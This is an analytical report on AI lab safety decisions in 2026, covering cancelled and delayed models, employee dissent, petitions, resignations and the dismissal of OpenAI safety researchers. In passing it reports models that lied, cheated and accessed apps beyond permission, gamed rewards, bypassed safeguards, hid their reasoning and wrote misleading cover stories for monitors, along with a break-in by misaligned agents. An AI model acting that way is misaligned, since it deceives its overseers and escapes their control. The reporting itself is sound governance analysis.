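
The *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It does not track a tendency to mislead users, so the cancellation fits better with the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o episode in 2025, under which deception or unreliability can block a launch. If that was the basis, OpenAI applied the rule at a difficult time, shortly before a developer conference where it usually presents new products.

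Other circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Customers therefore already had new models. On 29 September OpenAI added a section to the GPT-6 Astra system card on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, so the company had a new product that did not need the cancelled model. Altman had also publicly agreed that month with a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier development, so launching a model that had failed its alignment tests would have been awkward.

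It is not publicly known who made the decision. Under OpenAI's written rules, the decision belonged to Altman or someone Altman had designated. Jain's public explanation suggests that the head of safety supported it, but leaves unclear whether Jain had to persuade anyone.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the gap in its release schedule was short. To find out whether the stop also led to a safer model, an outsider would need both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

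### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

In mid-August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By November its leaders wanted a higher standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage, in which Amodei says that the company will spend most of the time protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment. No incident or suspected incident prompted the delay.

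Amodei also announced a pause in general releases of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The advantage of a fixed wait over case-by-case judgement is that testers get two weeks without anyone having to object, even when the model looks harmless.

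Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a response by Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a rival through a six-week delay while the rest of the industry and Anthropic's own researchers on smaller projects keep working.

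A delay can be useful even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive, as long as it makes one company's model harder to steal or better aligned. Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, although the essay adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

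### Whether anyone can overrule the leaders

| Stop | Stage | Stated reason | Who announced or explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning | Monitoring, alignment and containment had to improve | The company and its chief executive |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed alignment tests | The head of safety |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining | Higher standard of security and alignment | The chief executive |
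| Anthropic, November | General release | Filters against misuse had to improve | The chief executive |

These stops show that leaders of frontier labs will sometimes accept a real commercial cost for safety. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a launch gate can work, because specific test results counted against the model close to its release. Anthropic's training delay is weaker evidence about gates because it came before there was a model to test and, by Amodei's account, was a choice to raise the standard.

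None of the four cases shows a safety team stopping a launch that its leaders wanted. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra would have been much the same whether safety staff had argued for weeks to cancel the model or Altman had agreed within five minutes. In the known disagreements at OpenAI, leaders favored release. They launched the GPT-4o update despite expert testers' unease, and when two employees warned about monitoring, executives cited the release schedule.

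That record is incomplete because a company has little reason to announce that a committee overruled its chief executive, and even less to announce the reverse. Under OpenAI's written rules, only the board can overrule the company's leaders; the Safety Advisory Group cannot. Senator Blumenthal was addressing this gap in the record when he asked whether OpenAI had rejected any recommendations from the board's safety committee.

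There is a good argument for leaving the decision with the chief executive, because a two-week halt to training affects hundreds of people and expensive equipment, and a safety team would struggle to enforce one without the chief executive's support. But a stop that depends on the leaders' judgement is least reliable when that judgement is at fault. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and the stops of 2026 are evidence that they were willing.

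OpenAI could easily provide better evidence by publishing each year how often its Safety Advisory Group advised against a launch and how often leaders went ahead anyway, because it already records the group's recommendations.

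## What open disagreement inside a lab achieves

The chief executive of a frontier lab usually makes the final decision on a launch, so staff who object have to persuade the leaders or make the decision harder to defend. They can argue in meetings, file a formal objection, sign a public letter, talk to a journalist or resign. Disagreement takes time and strains working relationships, and dissenters are often wrong. The case for still tolerating it is based partly on experiments in which a dissenter improved other people's thinking without convincing them.

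### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

In 1987 the psychologists Charlan Nemeth and Julianne Kwan showed people strings of letters such as "tNOWap" and asked for the first three-letter word they noticed, which was usually "now". They then told some people that most of their group had first noticed "won", the same letters backwards, and told others that only one member had. On later strings, those told about a majority tended to read backwards too, and missed words that ran forwards. Those told about a lone dissenter read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words in total.

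Many organisations want this benefit without the friction, so they appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. In 2001 Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared such advocates with real dissenters. One person in each small group argued against the majority. In some groups this person sincerely disagreed, and in the others the experimenters had openly assigned the role. Some of the groups with an assigned advocate knew that the advocate agreed with the argument, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some did not know the advocate's real opinion.

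Sincere dissenters led their groups to more original solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate did. This was true even when the group knew that the advocate believed the argument, so assigning the role seems to have weakened the effect. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

These were short sessions with students who had no career or product at stake, and they measured how the students thought, not whether they made safer decisions. A devil's advocate also seems better than no opposition. In 1990 Charles Schwenk reviewed earlier experiments and found that people who heard a devil's advocate generally made better decisions than people who heard only an expert's recommendation.

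A lab that assigns someone to argue against every launch can expect some benefit, but colleagues may treat the argument as a performance and come away more confident. The lab would probably do better to find someone with real doubts and give that person time to prepare. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had such people among its expert testers, some of whom felt that the model was slightly off. Sincerity matters less in red-teaming, because a jailbreak works whether or not the person who found it is worried.

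### The Differing Professional Opinion programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, lets its own staff contest its decisions through a formal process called the Differing Professional Opinion programme. A case runs as follows:

1. An employee raises the disagreement informally with a supervisor.
2. If that does not settle it, the employee writes a submission that sets out the agency's position, the reasons for disagreeing and the likely consequences if nothing changes.
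3. A programme manager checks that the submission qualifies and passes it to the head of the relevant office.
4. The office head appoints a small panel, with one member drawn from names the employee has proposed.
5. The panel interviews the employee, writes down the concerns as it understands them, investigates and reports its recommendations.
6. The office head makes a decision and explains it to the employee in writing.
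7. The employee can appeal, in most cases to the agency's most senior staff official.
8. The agency publishes a short summary, and the employee can ask it to release the full file.

The programme gives individual employees the same right to an answer that a safety team can have. It also adds a review by colleagues who did not make the original decision, but it never gives the employee a veto.

In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the programme to argue that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed that the plant still met the terms of its licence. New research on nearby earthquake faults had raised estimates of how hard the ground might shake. The NRC rejected Peck's argument in 2014 and again on appeal, and the reactors kept running. But Peck received a reasoned answer, and the file became public, so outsiders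 could judge both sides.

Not all staff trust the process. The NRC forbids retaliation against people who use it, but a 2018 internal study reported that some employees who had used the agency's formal channels believed they had suffered for it, for example through worse appraisals. The process is also slow for an AI lab. A case can take many months, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after first announcing its doubts about the model. A lab would need a version that takes days, at least for objections to a launch.

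### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition to the US government, was the largest public statement by lab staff that year. It warns that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development across the industry.

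Signature counts differ because the number was rising. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, reported about a thousand on 28 July, and Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave a count of 1,134 for later that day. By 29 July the petition's website listed 1,171, and Boero (2026), in *Plus de 1 200 salariés d'OpenAI, Google et Anthropic veulent ralentir l'IA*, reported more than 1,200.

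The petition asked for the option to slow down later, as Stan explains, not for an immediate pause. Employees who signed it were hardly rebelling, since their leaders agreed with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The petition's main effect may have been to show staff that colleagues shared their concerns. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people who share a belief know that others share it too. A researcher who had worried in private could now look up the names of colleagues with the same worry. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, feared that safety work might not keep up when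 new models arrive every couple of weeks.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Researchers had left Anthropic and OpenAI over safety before, but these posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

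Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", that is, to AI that far exceeds human abilities and keeps making itself better. The posts made several separate claims:

- People who build AI sincerely believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many senior people sound calmer in the press than in private.
- Many people at OpenAI have not fully taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first.
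- A private company should not be the one to start such a gamble.
- Agreements between US labs have become more realistic since the Hugging Face break-in, but preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Coxon feared that competition would lead Anthropic to compromise safety, telling Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Coxon did not accuse the company of breaking its safety rules, and reported not having seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. An incident-reporting channel would have been little help with this complaint, because there was no incident to report. The complaint was about the company's strategy, which staff can see as well as anyone but only its leaders can change.

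Coxon's evidence had limits. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, after a longer period at OpenAI, and had trained models rather than tested their safety. But Coxon resigned two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, which cost Coxon money and removed any gain from a high valuation of the company. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI.

Colleagues' later statements did more to support Coxon's claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed the next day that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two other Anthropic researchers,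 Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

The replies are good evidence of what some people inside Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence about the danger itself, since Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate. Coxon left, but Hubinger, who agreed about the risk, stayed to work on it.

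Amodei answered within a week. According to paddo, he told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The day before, PBS News had covered his new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026). In the essay, Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The next two steps in Amodei's plan were common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at an agreement with authoritarian governments.

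In the essay, Amodei accepted much of Coxon's diagnosis but not the remedy. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary. They also disagreed about who should decide. Coxon did not want a private company to make this choice, but the first step of Amodei's plan let Anthropic set its own pace, with outsiders checking whether it kept its promises. Karpf (2026), writing from outside the industry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also questioned whether AI companies should regulate themselves and noted that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow.

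The timing does not show that Coxon's resignation led Amodei to write the essay. He gave two other reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. The blog post also describes the essay's launch as coordinated, with four chief executives in a single news cycle, which would have been hard to arrange in four days.

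### What researchers say they changed at OpenAI

Researchers and other employees at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

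An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately follow from how fast its technology is advancing. Other people close to the companies offered a third explanation, that executives had turned from resisting new rules to shaping them because public opposition to AI had grown and some regulation looked inevitable. All three explanations could be true. The cancelled donation is the easiest change to connect with dissent, because the researchers had criticised that particular group and Brockman could decide alone. The shift on legislation had more possible causes.

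These results also concern politics rather than how a company handles a particular model. Changing a company's position on a bill does not delay a product, so leaders can give way on it more easily than on a training run. There is little public evidence that open dissent by staff has stopped a launch.

### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates had spoken to Axios.

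Their technical worries were about training and monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at earning rewards by cheating or bypassing its safeguards. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for whoever was checking. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought also suggest this.

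The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports that objection, since the model that ran most of the agents had not been released. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

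All of this comes from people Axios did not name, so readers cannot tell how senior they are, how many work on safety, or how many still work at a lab. "Many employees" could be a large or small share of the research staff. Journalists are also more likely to hear from worried staff than from contented ones. But anonymity lets people describe an internal dispute without risking their jobs, and two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one.

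Several employees also told Axios that they feared executives would put profit before safety. Six days later, Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in releases and delay to pretraining. The delay cannot have been a response to the article, because a company spokesperson had already mentioned a delay in it. Staff concerns may have contributed to either decision, but Amodei has not said that they did.

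### When listening replaces acting

Companies can tolerate dissent because it changes so little. On 13 September paddo wrote that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". Employees may feel they have done their duty by speaking freely, and leaders may feel they have weighed the other side by listening.

James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the US government during the Vietnam War, described this process in a 1968 article in *The Atlantic*, "How Could Vietnam Happen?" When Under Secretary of State George Ball began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They asked for his objections from time to time, everyone felt better for having heard them, and the escalation continued. In Nemeth's terms, they had turned a sincere dissenter into an appointed one, whose arguments they could expect and discount.

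Anthropic's later record is partial evidence against the blog's verdict. November's training delay and release pause both set the company back somewhat, and both were steps in the direction Coxon wanted. But Anthropic still sets its own pace and has not stopped improving its models. If the delay had no connection with staff dissent, the objection also survives in a different form, which is that the company acted on its leaders' judgement and its researchers' public agreement had no bearing on the decision.

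A duty to give reasons would make it harder for a lab's leaders to hear objections and then ignore them. Under the NRC's programme, managers have to answer an engineer's argument in writing, and the engineer can appeal. No one at OpenAI or Anthropic had to give such an answer to the signatories of a petition or to an employee who posted on X. A lab could also record which objections changed a launch date, a safeguard or the terms of a test. If none did over several years, staff would have good reason to doubt that their leaders were open to persuasion.

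### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

Only some employees can publicly disagree with their company and keep their jobs. The best machine learning researchers are in very short supply, and in 2025 competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi reports that their perks include favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to post on X. One OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such researchers.

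A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose staff want a change that would cost the company 10 units. If the company ignores them, a leading researcher becomes 10 percentage points more likely to leave, and losing that person would cost 200. The expected loss is 20, so the company does better to make the change. Losing an ordinary on-call engineer would cost only 2, so the same rise in the chance of leaving is an expected loss of 0.2. The change would then be worth making only if more than 50 engineers felt equally strongly.

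Having scarce skills also lowers the personal risk of speaking up. A rival will quickly hire a famous researcher, while a junior tester may struggle to find similar work, and a foreign employee may depend on the company for a visa. Even researchers at OpenAI face limits. On 1 October, the company dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

Some people in Washington object to the influence that open disagreement gives a small group of researchers. Nobody elected the researchers or appointed them to run the company, and knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert in legislation. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another, and a source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

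The complaint applies to executives as well, since the public did not choose them either. It is also hard to call the changes that OpenAI's researchers say they won an attempt to gain unaccountable power, because they would make the company answer more to outsiders through transparency rules and independent audits.

Employees' bargaining power does not always make a lab more cautious. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, staff used the threat of leaving to defeat the only body that could overrule the company's leader. Researchers with valuable shares could use the same threat to oppose a long pause.

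The people with the most leverage are not always the first to see a problem. The early signs of the Hugging Face break-in reached an unnamed internal team and the staff on call. People in those jobs seldom have a large public following or offers from every rival, so they depend much more on rules that protect them when they speak up.

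## Confidentiality, dismissals and the fear of speaking

Almost anything an employee could tell an outsider about a danger in an unreleased model is confidential. Before OpenAI dismissed him on 1 October 2026, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak had investigated why the chain of thought in models like GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Safety researchers elsewhere would want to know the answer because other companies' models could develop the same problem, and competitors would want it in case the cause lies in the methods that made Astra so capable. A rule that keeps the answer from competitors also keeps it from outside safety researchers, unless the company makes an exception for them.

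### What labs have to protect

A lab's most valuable secret is its models' weights. Anyone who copies them has the whole model and can train away its safeguards, and the lab cannot get the copy back. Descriptions of security flaws are dangerous until someone fixes the flaws, which may be in another company's software. Records of an incident can contain passwords and victims' data. Training methods are trade secrets, and a lab whose methods leak may lose the lead that lets it delay without falling behind.

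A well-intentioned leak can still be dangerous. If an employee sends a transcript to a trusted researcher whose phone has been hacked, the hacker can read it too. A lab also cannot exempt its safety staff from confidentiality rules, because they work with unreleased models, often with the safeguards off, and know about flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If a lab excused everyone who claimed a safety motive, it would have to excuse thieves who claimed one.

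A lab that treats everything non-public as confidential leaves its staff no permitted way to tell outsiders about a danger. It can also use the rule to hide embarrassing facts that wouldn't help a thief or competitor. The Fortune article *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

### The exit agreements of 2024

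In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused, although by his account the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

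A confidentiality clause protects particular information, but a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions based on public facts. A former employee could have broken OpenAI's agreement just by saying that the company took too little care over safety.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. Within days OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless it was mutual. The threat could have worked without being carried out, because people who signed and kept quiet gave the company no reason to take their equity.

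### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 a group of current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Most had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and about half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it. The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

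- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits
- to give staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- to support "a culture of open criticism", in which staff can raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed"

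The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets employees judge when the internal process has failed and then publish the company's secrets. The signatories tried to limit this request by agreeing that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an anonymous process if the company had an adequate one.

### What changed, and what did not

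OpenAI met much of the first request when it dropped its exit terms. By September 2026, some of its staff were criticising it publicly under their own names. Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy to be allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10%. *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports both posts. Some disclosures also gained legal protection.

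Sharing information with outsiders remained risky. In spring 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety staff, for leaking information in a planning document that he had sent to outside researchers for comment six months earlier. He had also written a memo criticising the company's security. By his account, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him that it would have given him only a warning if he had not written the memo. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

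A few months later, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He also said that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what the company considered fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways" with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and described a pattern of misconduct. The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work with an external organisation that evaluates AI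 models.

All three worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Wang also coined the term "pacing", which became popular through the July petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

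The three gave their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They also described on X what the company had told them. The reasons in the table come from those posts, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not published a specific charge against any of them.

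| Person | Reason the company gave, by that person's account | That person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared company intellectual property. He kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |
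| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

Balesni's outside contacts were for a project to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. According to the letter, senior executives and board members knew about the project and, as Balesni understood it, supported it.

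On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique behind Astra that might make models harder to monitor. In the letter, the three also denied rumours that they were its source and wrote that the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They rejected another rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said the company had never raised it with them.

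OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, but praised their willingness to challenge ideas. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company's statement gave no further details.

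Later in the month, it emerged that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, and it limits the damage if someone steals a phone, but it also prevents an employer from later checking what its staff sent. If the messages concerned work, OpenAI could fairly object to their deletion on procedural grounds. However, the deletion does not show that the messages contained secrets, and it may have destroyed evidence that would have cleared the three researchers.

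### What is established and what is disputed

It is established that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, that dealing with METR was part of Korbak's job, and that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. The company and the dismissed employees also agree on policy, at least in public. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the employees' letter to bring in outside auditors, keep models monitorable and preserve open discussion with outside safety researchers.

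The two sides disagree about whether the three broke the rules in force at the time, whether any secret reached anyone unauthorized, and whether rule-breaking was the real reason for the dismissals. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

OpenAI does not seem to dismiss people just for criticising it. Hundreds of its employees signed the petition and some voiced alarm about AI on X, yet it dismissed only three. OpenAI could still have retaliated in a narrower way, if many staff broke the same rules and it enforced them only against people who were a nuisance. Under Reason's substitution test, from aviation, if other employees in the same jobs would have written to METR in the same way, the fault was probably in the rules or in how managers applied them. The three in effect claim to pass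 this test, because they write that their conduct was normal until their dismissal.

To check that claim, an outsider would need to know what the three sent, what the policy said that day, and how OpenAI treated others who did something similar. Twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives requested some of this information on 29 October, in a letter led by Greg Casar of Texas. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November.

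The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI could hardly agree to that without limits, since safety information includes lists of unfixed security flaws. But the lawmakers had a reason to distrust voluntary disclosure, because in August OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar without mentioning the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

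According to KFGO, a US radio station, The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Aschenbrenner's case also involved outside researchers, but this one did not. In all three cases OpenAI dismissed someone who had disagreed with it and gave another reason for doing so. Outsiders cannot tell from this alone whether the reason was genuine or an excuse.

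### OpenAI's evaluator programme in November

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors less access. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilot projects with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, so its work with METR continued.

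The fear about access was better founded. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

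No public information connects the narrower access to the dismissals. A company that had just accused three employees of mishandling information would be cautious about letting outsiders in, but it might have been just as cautious without the dispute.

### How a justified dismissal can silence colleagues

A chilling effect occurs when staff stay silent because of what they saw happen to someone else. Even a fair dismissal can cause one, because colleagues react to what they know about it. If they know only that someone lost a job after talking to an evaluator, the safest response is to talk less to evaluators.

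As a hypothetical example, suppose messages to an evaluator range from level 1, which repeats public facts, to level 10, which reveals the company's most valuable secrets. The company allows messages up to level 6 but has never written this down. It fairly dismisses someone for a level 8 message but tells nobody why. Colleagues now think the limit is equally likely to be any level from 2 to 7.

A message at level 2 is still safe. Each level above that adds a one-in-six chance of having crossed the limit. If crossing it leads to dismissal one time in ten, and losing the job is a loss of 100, each extra level adds an expected loss of

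1/6 × 1/10 × 100 ≈ 1.7

If each extra level of detail is worth only 1 to the employee, they stop at level 2. The company then loses the detail from levels 3 to 6, all of which it was willing to share. If it had published the limit, careful staff would have shared detail up to level 6 without fear, and the company could still have dismissed the person who sent the level 8 message.

Secrecy about what employees are allowed to say also deters the wrong people, because careful employees hold back while those who never thought much about the rules will probably carry on as before.

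Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. This is second-hand evidence from people who no longer worked at OpenAI and had a stake in the dispute. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic still talked to Axios, so the dismissals did not silence everyone. But they talked anonymously, as some sources had before October. OpenAI could find better evidence in its own records by comparing how often staff raised concerns or contacted evaluators before and after 1 October.

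### Written rules for contact with evaluators

The open letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that staff know the limits. Clear written rules would also help the company's security team by making violations easier to prove.

Transluce has published some of the terms of its pilot with OpenAI. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use several models, including at least one unreleased model, and read their full chains of thought. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. In return, Transluce can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted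 report, and Transluce can raise disagreements with the committee. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI.

Apollo Research has a similar right to explain its working conditions, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo is sending six people for four months.

These terms protect OpenAI's secrets while making it harder for the company to hide how much it held back. But they mainly cover the evaluators. Korbak and Balesni got into trouble as employees dealing with outsiders, and an employee needs to know what a quick message to an evaluator may contain. OpenAI lists a protocol for employee discussions among the rules for its pilot. To answer an employee's practical questions, such a protocol would have to be about as specific as this invented example:

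| What the employee wants to share | Rule |
|---|---|
| Results and transcripts that the evaluator's contract covers | Share them on a logged company channel without asking |
| Design details of an unreleased model | Ask a named person, who must answer within one working day |
| Model weights, passwords or unfixed security flaws | Never share them informally |
| Evidence that managers are hiding a danger from the evaluator | Take it to the board's safety committee, without going through those managers |

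A logged channel would also remove the problem with Signal, because staff who used it could prove what they had sent and the company would have little reason to look at anyone's personal phone. But people speak less frankly when they know someone may read their messages later. A company could reduce this effect by letting only the security team and the board's committee read the log, and only after a specific complaint.

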